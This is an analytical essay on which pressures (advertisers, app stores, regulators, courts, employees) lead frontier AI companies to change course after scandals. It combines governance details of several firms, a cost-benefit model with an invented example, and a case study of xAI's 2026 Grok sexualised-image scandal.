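# What changes the conduct of frontier AI companies after a public scandal

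## Which companies, which pressures, and what counts as change

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A scandal is a publicly reported failure or misdeed that leads outsiders to demand a change. The company involved almost always replies, and sometimes it also changes something, such as switching off a feature or rewriting a rule. It is hard to tell what caused the change because critics, customers, advertisers, app stores, regulators, courts and employees tend to apply pressure at about the same time, as they did when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. Companies also have their own reasons for explaining a change one way rather than another.

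A lever is any means by which outsiders or staff can make a company worse off if it doesn't change. How well a lever works depends a good deal on the company. Advertisers have no hold over a company that sells no advertising, and shareholders have little hold over a chief executive who controls most of the votes. So it matters, even before a scandal starts, who can overrule each company's chief executive and where its money comes from.

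### Who can overrule the chief executive, and who pays

xAI no longer stands alone. It acquired X, the social network that used to be Twitter, in March 2025, and Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). (An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before its initial public offering, or IPO, the first sale of its shares to the public.) SpaceX has two main classes of stock. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, and the Class B holders also elect a majority of the board on their own. Musk, who is both chief executive and chairman, controls the Class B vote.

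That makes him a controlling owner, a person with enough votes or shares that other investors and the board cannot overrule or remove them. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of all votes at 85.1% before the offering. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported, investment-fund overseers objected that the structure would give him 79% control with 42% of the equity. They added that only the Class B shares can vote him out as chief executive, chairman or director, so he cannot be removed without his own votes. The public offering diluted Class B's voting power only slightly. By the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B carried about 87% of all votes in mid-October.

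An advertiser who leaves X in 2026 takes away a much smaller part of what Musk's company earns than one who left Twitter, which earned most of its money from advertising. X now belongs to SpaceX, which has several larger sources of income. SpaceX earns money from satellite internet subscribers, launches for governments and private customers, advertising and subscriptions on X, and increasingly from renting out computers. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion from computing leases, the coding tool Cursor and Grok, more than the Starlink satellite business brought in. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, found that Anthropic, a direct competitor that rents computers from SpaceX, expects its payments to reach $3.1 billion a month (which would be $9.3 billion a quarter),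 though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Mark Zuckerberg holds a similar position at Meta as chief executive and chairman. Webull, a brokerage, puts his share of the votes at about 60%, again through shares with extra votes. Meta differs in that almost all its income comes from advertising, so advertisers can put pressure on him by withholding their spending, even though shareholders could not vote him out.

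Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent, but the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes and can overrule him if they agree. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and much of the rest comes from cloud computing and subscriptions.

OpenAI has no controlling shareholder. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. An earlier nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models, and it depends heavily on investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a $122 billion fundraising round in March at a valuation of about $852 billion, and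 CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported the company's first formal step towards selling shares to the public. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that a public listing would push it to earn more that way. If so, advertisers will gain leverage over OpenAI that they lacked when its money came from subscriptions and investors.

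Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). Since the November 2026 offering, that majority has been four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the other three directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

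On paper, directors chosen by the trust can overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, though how independent that check is remains debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's membership partly supports that description. Lichtenberg lists the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Like SpaceX, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, but nobody at Anthropic has as much control as Musk has at SpaceX, because the founders need a majority among themselves and still do not pick most of the board.

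Anthropic sells no advertising. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) traces all of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 to subscriptions and metered use of its models. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), metered use made up 80% of that revenue, much of it without any long-term commitment, so many customers could cut their spending without breaking a contract. Fried reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.

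Those three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computers and compete with it. According to Zinner, Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Any power they have over Anthropic comes from contracts. Zinner cautions that contractual rights are not evidence that a supplier has ever used them to pressure Anthropic.

### The levers

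Seven levers recur in AI scandals:

- Norm-based criticism appeals to what is right or expected, and carries no penalty beyond disapproval.
- Customers cancel and take their payments to a competitor.
- Advertisers stop buying space, usually to keep their brands away from the offending material.
- Gatekeepers, meaning firms whose service another company needs to reach or charge its users, such as app stores and card networks, threaten to cut the company off.
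- Regulators or legislators open an inquiry, which is a demand for information or an investigation before any finding or penalty.
- Courts or regulators issue a binding order, which the company must obey on pain of a penalty or loss of access to a market.
- Employees protest, threaten to leave or resign, and the work they know how to do may stop or move to a rival.

Shareholders are not on the list because they can rarely force these companies to do anything. In an ordinary vote, Musk, Zuckerberg, the two Google founders together and Anthropic's seven founders together can outvote all the other shareholders in their companies. Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price hurts a company that needs to raise money or pays its staff in stock.

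Franzen notes that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic about privacy, data protection and product safety. The demand causes Anthropic some trouble and expense, but it does not establish that the company did anything wrong or require it to change a product.

These pressures also trigger one another. Criticism by itself does not hurt an owner who is indifferent to it, but it is how customers, advertisers and regulators learn of a scandal. The owner may ignore every article and still lose money when those groups react.

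### From a statement to a change in who decides

"The company responded" can mean very different things. Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, runs a chatbot that can imitate anyone's voice from a ten-second recording, and fraudsters use it to telephone people while posing as their children. Critics demand that Larkspur stop cloning voices without the speaker's consent. Its possible responses form a rough scale:

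1. A statement. Larkspur expresses concern, or denies the story, or promises a review. The product works as before.
2. A partial concession, which meets some of the demand and leaves part of the harmful conduct possible. Larkspur limits voice cloning to paying customers, and fraudsters with a credit card carry on.
3. Removal of a feature. Larkspur turns voice cloning off for everybody.
4. A changed policy. Larkspur adopts a rule that none of its products, present or future, will imitate a living person without proof of consent.
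5. A change in who decides. Larkspur gives an outside committee the power to block a release, or replaces the executive who approved this one.

A concession is any change in product, policy or practice that a company makes under pressure, so any response beyond a statement can qualify. The scale orders responses by how far they bind the company's decisions, from those that bind none to those that bind decisions nobody has yet foreseen. It does not measure how much harm they prevent. Turning off the voice tool may protect more people next week than a new committee does in a year, and a crude filter that works is more useful than a policy no one enforces. A response's place on the scale depends on what the product does when someone tries it, so a press release announcing that cloning has ended counts as a statement if cloning still works.

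Changing who makes decisions at a company requires the agreement of whoever makes them now, or of someone who can overrule them. At SpaceX, Musk would have to consent unless there were a binding order. At OpenAI, the Foundation could in principle impose such a change on Altman through the board. The same demand may therefore be realistic at one company and close to hopeless at another.

### Telling what caused a change

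Four tests help to separate a change that a lever produced from one that merely came after it. None is enough alone.

Timing is the first thing to check because dates are usually easy to find. A change that comes soon after a pressure is applied may be its result, but if the change comes months later, the delay needs an explanation. Companies also act on warnings. A firm that expects a ban in March may give way in February, and the public record will then show a concession with no order before it. The date that matters is when the company learned what was coming, which outsiders seldom know.

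A company's own explanation for a change is also evidence, but the company has a stake in which explanation people believe. Executives have good reason to credit their own values, since admitting that a boycott worked encourages more boycotts. They may also blame a regulator for a change they wanted anyway but expected customers to dislike. Statements to investors in official filings, or to a court under oath, deserve more trust than a blog post because the law punishes false statements in those settings.

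Another way to judge whether a pressure caused a change is to look at what happened where it was absent, such as in other countries, in the company's other products, or at rivals that offer the same feature. If a court in one country orders a feature off and it disappears only there, the order is by far the best explanation. If it disappears worldwide, the evidence that the order was the cause is weaker, because some other pressure may have been at work or the company may have found it cheaper to maintain a single version.

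A concession persists if, months later, it is still in force and still works when tested. Persistence matters because a safeguard that lapses stops protecting people, and because it offers evidence about what caused the change. If a company restores a feature soon after advertisers return, their absence probably kept it off. A lasting change is harder to explain, because managers may have come to agree with their critics, fear another round of pressure, or see no profit in reversing it.

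Larkspur shows why timing has to be combined with the others. On Monday a newspaper reports the telephone frauds. On Tuesday the company's largest advertiser suspends its spending. On Thursday a national regulator demands documents, and on Friday Larkspur turns voice cloning off. Campaigners credit the advertiser, the regulator's supporters credit the inquiry, and the timing fits both claims. But Larkspur's managers may have decided on the change when they read the newspaper on Monday and needed four days to make it, in which case neither the advertiser nor the inquiry mattered.

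These explanations predict different things in other circumstances. Suppose Larkspur also sells an app that carries no advertising, it operates in countries where the regulator has no power, and the advertiser comes back in March while the inquiry is still open.

| If the cause was | In the app without advertising | Beyond the regulator's reach | After the advertiser returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertiser | Cloning stays on | Cloning goes off | Cloning comes back |
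| The inquiry | Cloning goes off | Cloning stays on | Cloning stays off |
| The newspaper report alone | Cloning goes off | Cloning goes off | Cloning stays off |

These are tendencies, since a company that prefers one version of its product everywhere will make the three columns harder to tell apart. Still, if the company turns cloning off in the app that has no advertising and keeps it off after March, the case that the advertiser caused the change is weak, even if the dates suggest it did.

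The table leaves out two possibilities. Larkspur might have kept voice cloning if it had faced only the lost advertising or only the inquiry, and ended it because it faced both at once. Or either pressure alone might have been enough, in which case neither can be singled out as the cause, because Larkspur would have ended voice cloning even without it.

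## When a company gives way: the costs of resisting and of conceding

Before a company changes anything, someone there has to decide that changing will hurt less than refusing. A simple model of that decision helps to predict which pressures will move which owners. The company concedes when

C < wR + pL

- C is the cost of conceding, meaning the profit the company gives up plus the expense of making the change.
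- R is the damage from disapproval itself, such as embarrassment and lost standing. It is the sum that an owner who minded fully would pay to avoid them.
- w is the weight the owner gives to disapproval. An owner with w = 1 minds it fully and an owner with w = 0 does not mind it at all.
- L is the loss that a third party, such as an app store, a regulator or a large advertiser, could impose.
- p is the chance that the third party will impose that loss if the company refuses.

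The expected loss is pL, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million counts as $10 million. If several third parties might act, each adds its own pL.

Revenue lost from customers or advertisers belongs in pL, even when they leave because they disapprove. Including it elsewhere as well would count it twice.

A company's response depends partly on how much its decision-makers mind the criticism. Business Daily Africa's *How CEOs respond to external activists, community pressures* describes research by Neville, Rizzi and Lovelace in which chief executives' own values shaped how their companies answered activists. That influence should be greatest where nobody can overrule the chief executive, as at SpaceX. Where directors have to agree, those who mind the criticism may outvote those who don't.

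### One scandal, two owners

Larkspur, the invented company whose voice-cloning tool helps fraudsters, is again the example, and the figures are invented too. Turning the tool off for everybody would cost $40 million a year in profit (C = 40). Someone who minds the disapproval fully would count it as a $60 million loss (R = 60). At first, no third party threatens to act.

An owner with w = 1 compares 40 with 60 and turns the tool off. If that owner sells Larkspur to someone with w = 0, the right-hand side falls to zero and the tool stays on, though the frauds and the newspaper articles are the same. Doubling the criticism from 60 to 120 makes no difference, because it is still multiplied by zero.

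Now suppose an app store is considering removing Larkspur's app, which would cost the company $1 billion. If the chance of removal is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million and the indifferent owner still refuses. At 5% it is $50 million, and he gives way, even though no amount of criticism could move him. The break-even probability is C divided by L, which is 4%.

When w is zero, the company weighs only pL against C. Critics can then matter only by making a third party more likely to act (raising p), increasing what it could take away (raising L), or making the change less burdensome (lowering C). When the third party is an advertiser that might leave, L is much smaller at SpaceX than it was at Twitter. Baron (2012), an economist, distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find benefits in a change, which can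 lower C.

### Why concessions are often partial

Suppose Larkspur has a third choice, which is to limit voice cloning to paying customers at a cost of $8 million. The app store would then be less likely to act, because Larkspur could point to a safeguard, but most of the disapproval would remain.

| Larkspur's choice | Cost of the change | Chance of removal | Expected loss | Total if w = 0 | Disapproval that remains | Total if w = 1 |
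|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Limit cloning to paying customers | 8 | 2% | 20 | **28** | 45 | 73 |
| Turn cloning off for everybody | 40 | 0% | 0 | 40 | 0 | **40** |

*Invented figures, in millions of dollars. Bold marks the cheapest choice for each owner.*

The indifferent owner limits cloning to paying customers, although he would have turned it off entirely if his only other choice had been to do nothing. The fully concerned owner turns it off. With these figures, the owner's choice changes from limiting cloning to turning it off when w is a little over a quarter.

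An owner with w = 0 will therefore choose the change with the lowest sum of its own cost and the expected loss that remains. That loss depends on p, and p depends on what the app store notices and is willing to act on, which may have little to do with how many people the fraudsters still deceive. So the model predicts partial concessions that fit whatever the third party checks. If the app store tested the product again and the chance of removal after the partial step were 4% instead of 2%, that step would cost 48 in total, and turning cloning off would be cheaper.

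A company can lower p without changing its product. *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands* (Gutiérrez-Rincón, 2014) sets out Christine Oliver's 1991 list of five ways organisations respond to outside pressure: they acquiesce, compromise, avoid the need to conform, defy the demand openly, or manipulate it by trying to change what it requires. Lobbying a regulator to soften a rule is manipulation in this sense, and if it costs less than $8 million, Larkspur's indifferent owner may prefer it to any safeguard.

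Oliver expected organisations to acquiesce when they depend heavily on whoever is making the demand and when the law can coerce them. Both conditions fit pL. She also expected them to acquiesce when doing so brings legitimacy or when many of their peers have already conformed voluntarily. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), a blog post on her theory, questions the point about peers, because an organisation that ignores a voluntary practice faces less pushback. That objection applies most clearly to an owner with w = 0, who has no reason to copy a rival's safeguard unless the rival's example makes someone more likely to punish him.

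Even a token concession, such as a committee created for show, may slowly raise w. In Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Activism Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, the management scholar Brayden King described a study in which companies with a social responsibility committee were more receptive to activists in the long run.

### Early, late or not at all

The inequality treats a scandal as a single decision with nothing before or after it. In practice, companies can give way before anyone has threatened them, or delay for years.

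Baron uses the term "private politics" for contests in which activists press a company directly, without going through lawmakers or law enforcement. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2006) models a campaign as a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a harm if the company refuses. The company concedes if the reward plus the harm is at least as large as the profit it would give up. This condition is close to the inequality above, with wR + pL as the harm and a reward added.

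Their model gives another reason to expect partial concessions, in this case before a campaign begins. Campaigns cost money and may fail, so an activist will accept less than the full demand to avoid running one. In the version they solve, if the activist believes there is a 60% chance that the company would respond to a campaign, the company can prevent one by making 30% of the change the activist would otherwise demand. The share is always half the probability. This works only if threats are not too expensive for the activist compared with rewards, and if the activist can credibly promise not to treat the 30% as a new starting point and demand more.

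That fear of further demands is the problem of precedent. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists prefer targets that are likely to respond and demand more of them, so a company has reason to look tougher than it is. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) gives the example of BP, which won praise from environmentalists for promising to cut its carbon emissions. When BP later sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, campaigners held it to the image it had built. If Larkspur thinks giving way will bring a second demand, with an even chance of costing another $30 million, the expected cost of conceding is $55 million, and a 5% chance of losing the app store is no longer enough to justify it.

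An owner known for ignoring criticism gains from that reputation, because activists who expect nothing from him may spend their effort on a rival who will listen, even if the rival's product does more harm. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014) reach a related result in *Private Politics and Public Interest*. In their model, the standard case in which a campaign benefits society involves a company that cares intensely about its reputation.

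Delaying a concession also lets a company keep earning. Larkspur earns about $3.3 million a month from voice cloning, so if the app store will not decide for six months, Larkspur keeps more than $16 million by waiting five months to concede. As Baron recounts, Coca-Cola answered a Greenpeace campaign at the time of the 2000 Sydney Olympics by announcing that it would stop using certain greenhouse gases in its refrigeration by the 2004 Games in Athens. Critics quickly got a commitment, which Coca-Cola had four years to carry out. If the chance of a penalty does not rise in the meantime, an owner will tend to wait until just before a deadline to give way.

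Some owners gain attention or supporters from a fight, so their w is negative. If Larkspur's owner has w = −0.5, disapproval is worth $30 million to him, and he will turn cloning off only if the chance of losing the app store exceeds 7%. Each further denunciation raises that threshold.

A company may also fight because it expects to win. The brewer Anheuser-Busch did so in 1982, when Jesse Jackson threatened a boycott unless it gave Black-owned businesses a larger share of its trade. According to Baron, a vice-president held press conferences about the company's minority programmes in the cities where Jackson was appearing. Jackson eventually said that his earlier view of the company might have come from a failure of communication. A defensible record and good relations with Black leaders in its home city helped Anheuser-Busch.

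Owners also sometimes concede because they come to believe their critics are right. An owner with a low w, who doesn't care what other people think, may still change a product after seeing evidence that it hurts people.

### Why firms comply

Researchers disagree most about how often anyone concedes out of conviction. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, separates three motives for socially responsible spending: profit, altruism and an activist's threats. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the targeted company weighs only profits, rewards and harms. Disapproval counts when it can hurt the company, and the model leaves out a manager's conscience.

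Ayres and Braithwaite think this leaves out much of what moves executives. *Responsive Regulation* (1992) draws on Braithwaite's years of interviewing people and observing inspectors at work. Executives whose companies had been through publicity crises generally valued a good reputation for its own sake, though serious financial damage was not widespread. In the terms used here, their w was well above zero. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, explaining that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what residents needed.

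Executives have good reason to describe themselves as responsible, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that what executives said often did not match what they did. The nursing homes are better evidence because some managers spent money even when pL was close to zero. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that the same person may act for profit one month and out of conscience the next.

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, take a position between these views. A social licence is the acceptance that a business needs from its neighbours and the wider public, beyond what the law requires. They studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through about 70 interviews. Many mills did more than the law demanded, and one had spent $13 million on odour controls that no law required. But managers tended to describe such spending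 as risk management. Neighbours could delay permits, bring lawsuits or press politicians for tighter rules, and campaigners could turn customers away, so disapproval worked largely by raising p.

Outside pressure sometimes failed when it could not threaten a company with much damage. One Canadian mill ignored complaints about unsightly effluent drying on the river bank, confident that the local group had too little political, legal or scientific support to hurt it. The study also compared two mills in the same US state, under the same laws. The one on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and environmental groups, had an exemplary record, while the one in a remote company town lagged behind. This comparison is good evidence that outside pressure matters but weaker evidence about motives, since the city mill's managers may have feared losses, disliked the disapproval, or both.

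In *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham found a different mix of motives among the managers they interviewed in electroplating and chemicals, almost half of whom gave moral or law-abiding reasons for complying. Yet their 2009 paper, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, found that small trucking companies faced hardly any social pressure over their diesel fumes, and concluded that big improvements would need strong direct regulation. Frontier AI companies are well known, so R is rarely small for them, but their owners differ in how much they mind it.

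In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) studied which demands succeed, using more than 600 environmental actions that campaigners and other outside groups took against US companies between 1971 and 2003. They argue that a demand's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company, so the same group can have power over one firm but not another.

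Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* reports that companies have responded more to groups with more financial assets, to issues the public seems to find legitimate, and to requests that also target other companies. Wealthy groups can impose larger losses on a company. The effect of legitimacy is harder to interpret, because a cause with public support both embarrasses a company's owner and makes regulators and customers more likely to act. A demand on several companies may succeed because conceding puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to concede too.

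The choice of tactic also matters. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that protests and boycotts were associated with greater media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes with investors' perceptions of risk. For an owner with a low w, a lawsuit should therefore count for more than a protest that produces only headlines.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

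A regulator usually cannot tell in advance whether a company will respond to persuasion or only to a penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite propose trying persuasion first and escalating if it fails. They arrange the steps in a pyramid, with the most common at the bottom: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence to operate and finally its permanent loss. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator should ease off.

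Persuasion comes first because it is cheap and because punishment can insult people who meant to comply and make them resist. But people who care only about money can exploit a system that relies on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with US price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

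The middle steps matter because people often do not believe the most drastic threats. Suppose a regulator could close Larkspur, at a cost of $1 billion, but everyone thinks the chance of this is 1%. The expected cost is $10 million. A 90% chance of a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $45 million, enough to make the indifferent owner turn cloning off. Escalation also makes delay less attractive, because a company that stalls faces a larger penalty at the next step.

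At first, the theory rested more on logic than on evidence. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite notes that a study of 96 Australian agencies found some with enormous powers they hardly ever used, but could not measure whether those agencies achieved more than others. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite lists newer studies that support the approach, and warns that companies' money will corrupt regulators unless outside groups take part. Without those groups, a company can lower p by winning over the regulator.

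A few owners will not respond to any penalty short of closure. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the government close their homes. Larger fines do little to change such owners, and Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators need legal powers to stop the harmful activity itself, such as revoking a licence or moving the residents out.

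## The Grok image scandal of 2026: every pressure on one owner

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available on its own website, in a separate phone app, and on X, where anyone can address its public account in a post. According to the Amsterdam District Court (2026), Musk announced on or around 29 December 2025 that X users could have Grok edit images posted on the platform. Users were soon asking it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

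Critics, regulators, national governments and Apple all demanded changes within about a month, and a court ordered some in March. Nobody inside the company could overrule Musk, who at first laughed the matter off. He still made concessions within about two weeks, but it is hard to tell which of these pressures led him to do so.

### From the launch to the January limits

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge of interest to 31 December, when Musk posted Grok-made pictures of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In the nine days from then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

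Estimates of how many images were sexual depend on the definition used. The New York Times, where the three reporters work, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. It cautiously estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated about 65%, or roughly three million, using a wider definition that included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated 23,338 overall. Because that estimate rests on so few images, chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, which puts the low end close to 19,000.

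At first the surge looked good for business. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. French prosecutors later suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), but nobody has proved this. If the editing tool was drawing people to X, limiting it meant losing traffic, and an owner who enjoys a fight had little reason to accept that just to quiet his critics.

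The company nevertheless changed the product several times in the first half of January, while the pressure on it grew:

- On about 4 January, by its own later account, xAI strengthened the filters that stop Grok from making sexual images of children.
- On 8 January by the Times's dating, or 9 January by the Amsterdam court's, X limited Grok's image tools to paying users.
- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok before the middle of the month. The Philippines also blocked it in January.
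- On 12 January Britain's communications regulator opened a formal case, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).
- Late on 14 January xAI announced wider restrictions.

Conger and colleagues found that limiting the tool to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, but anyone with a subscription could still make them. Larkspur's indifferent owner preferred the same partial concession.

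The restrictions of 14 January went further. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user. xAI also said it would block images of people in skimpy attire in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name. According to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*, the news agency's reporters could still get sexualised images from the chatbot in private until 14 January. On 15 January that no longer seemed possible in at least some countries.

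### The case for xAI

xAI's main defence is that the people who type the requests are responsible for the results. At the start of January X's safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences, in a statement that appears in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company later acted on this. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported in July that it had taken a man in South Carolina to court, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

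xAI also argued at a hearing in Amsterdam in March that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users do, the Cyprus Mail reported. Musk accused critics of wanting censorship. Similarly, xAI is challenging a Minnesota law against such images on the grounds that it violates the constitutional right to free speech.

Some of this is fair. Users did ask for the images, often knowing that the person in the photograph would object. Filters do fail, because people reword a request until it gets through. And a company can object to a badly drafted law without defending the conduct the law targets.

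The claim that little more could be done is weaker. The sexual share of Grok's output on X fell steeply within about two weeks, so xAI evidently could prevent much of it once it tried. Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

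The company weakened its own case in the Amsterdam District Court by arguing both that its safeguards made it impossible to generate sexual images of children with Grok and that no one could technically guarantee full compliance. The court noted that the two claims are inconsistent.

### Apple's private threat

Apple made no public comment at the height of the scandal. In January, US senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey wrote to Apple and Google, urging them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Apple has long defended its control over which apps iPhone owners can install by saying that its review process keeps them safer. The senators wrote that leaving Grok alone would undermine that claim with the public and in court, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

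Apple replied to the senators on 30 January, a date that comes from The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. The reply stayed private until NBC News obtained it and reported on it in April. It gives this sequence of events:

1. Apple received complaints and saw the news coverage. It found X and Grok in violation of its guidelines and told the developers of both apps to plan better content moderation.
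2. The company submitted an updated Grok app. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. The company submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that without further changes it could remove the app.
4. After more discussion and more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

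9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter at length. All the events in the letter had happened by 30 January, but Apple gave no public date for either rejection.

Apple escalated much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend to regulators. It asked for a plan, then refused an update, then threatened removal, and at each step the next penalty was credible. Unlike most regulators, Apple could examine every new version before release and act without first proving anything to a judge. xAI would also have lost customers in every country at once if Apple had removed the app.

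Apple's standard was only "substantially improved", though, and Apple itself decided what met it. Apple also earns money from the apps it polices. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a finding by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that the two companies had together taken $3.9 billion from apps that can make fake nudes. Sherman, a campaigner who wants the apps removed, counts Grok among them, so part of that sum presumably comes from people who pay for Grok for other reasons.

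Much less is known about Google, which got the same request from the senators. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reports that neither Google nor Apple shared a reply at the time. No action by Google against Grok or X has come to light. It may have applied pressure in private, as Apple did, or done nothing. Sherman notes that both stores still offered Grok in December.

### Which pressures could have caused the change

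On 15 January Reuters credited regulators with "a rare win" for forcing xAI to act. In April, once Apple's letter was public, MacRumors called Apple the instigator of the changes. Each explanation fitted what outsiders knew at the time, but both call for caution because another private letter could emerge and change the explanation again.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares two samples of images from Grok's account on X. In the first, from 25 December to 1 January, around half of the images showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. In the second, from 13 to 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

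Charging for the tool should reduce the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce the share that were sexual. The drop in that share therefore suggests that xAI had also started filtering requests, or that users had stopped asking for things they expected Grok to refuse. Much of the improvement on X had probably happened before xAI announced its wider restrictions late on 14 January, so nothing that began after that date can explain that part of it.

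| Pressure | What the company stood to lose | When it began | Could it explain the fall on X by 14 January? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Standing, and the goodwill of users and officials | Around the New Year | Yes |
| Country blocks | All of Grok's users in the country | By mid-January | Yes, for Indonesia and Malaysia |
| Ofcom | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or a court-ordered block in Britain | Formal case on 12 January | Yes, if X was acting on earlier warnings |
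| Apple | The iPhone app | Some time in January | Only if Apple made its first demands early in the month |
| European Commission | A fine, or suspension as a last resort | Formal case on 26 January | Not the formal case, though officials had already complained |
| Dutch lawsuit | €100,000 a day for each company | Demand letter on 4 February | No |

Where the limits applied is better evidence of what moved xAI than the dates are. The clearest clue is xAI's promise, in the January package, to block images in places "where it's illegal". Apple's guidelines and public embarrassment do not vary by country, so a company worried only about those would have had no reason to treat countries differently. The promise was therefore very likely a response to governments.

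In its January update, AI Forensics reported that Grok's own site and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than the Grok account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that the company had not extended the restrictions on X to either of them. If Musk had decided that undressing people without their consent was wrong, he would probably have restricted the more explicit tool too. Instead, the company restricted Grok on X, where journalists and regulators could count the images, but not on the site and app, where users made them in private. The model of an indifferent owner predicts this kind of partial concession, shaped by what outsiders can check.

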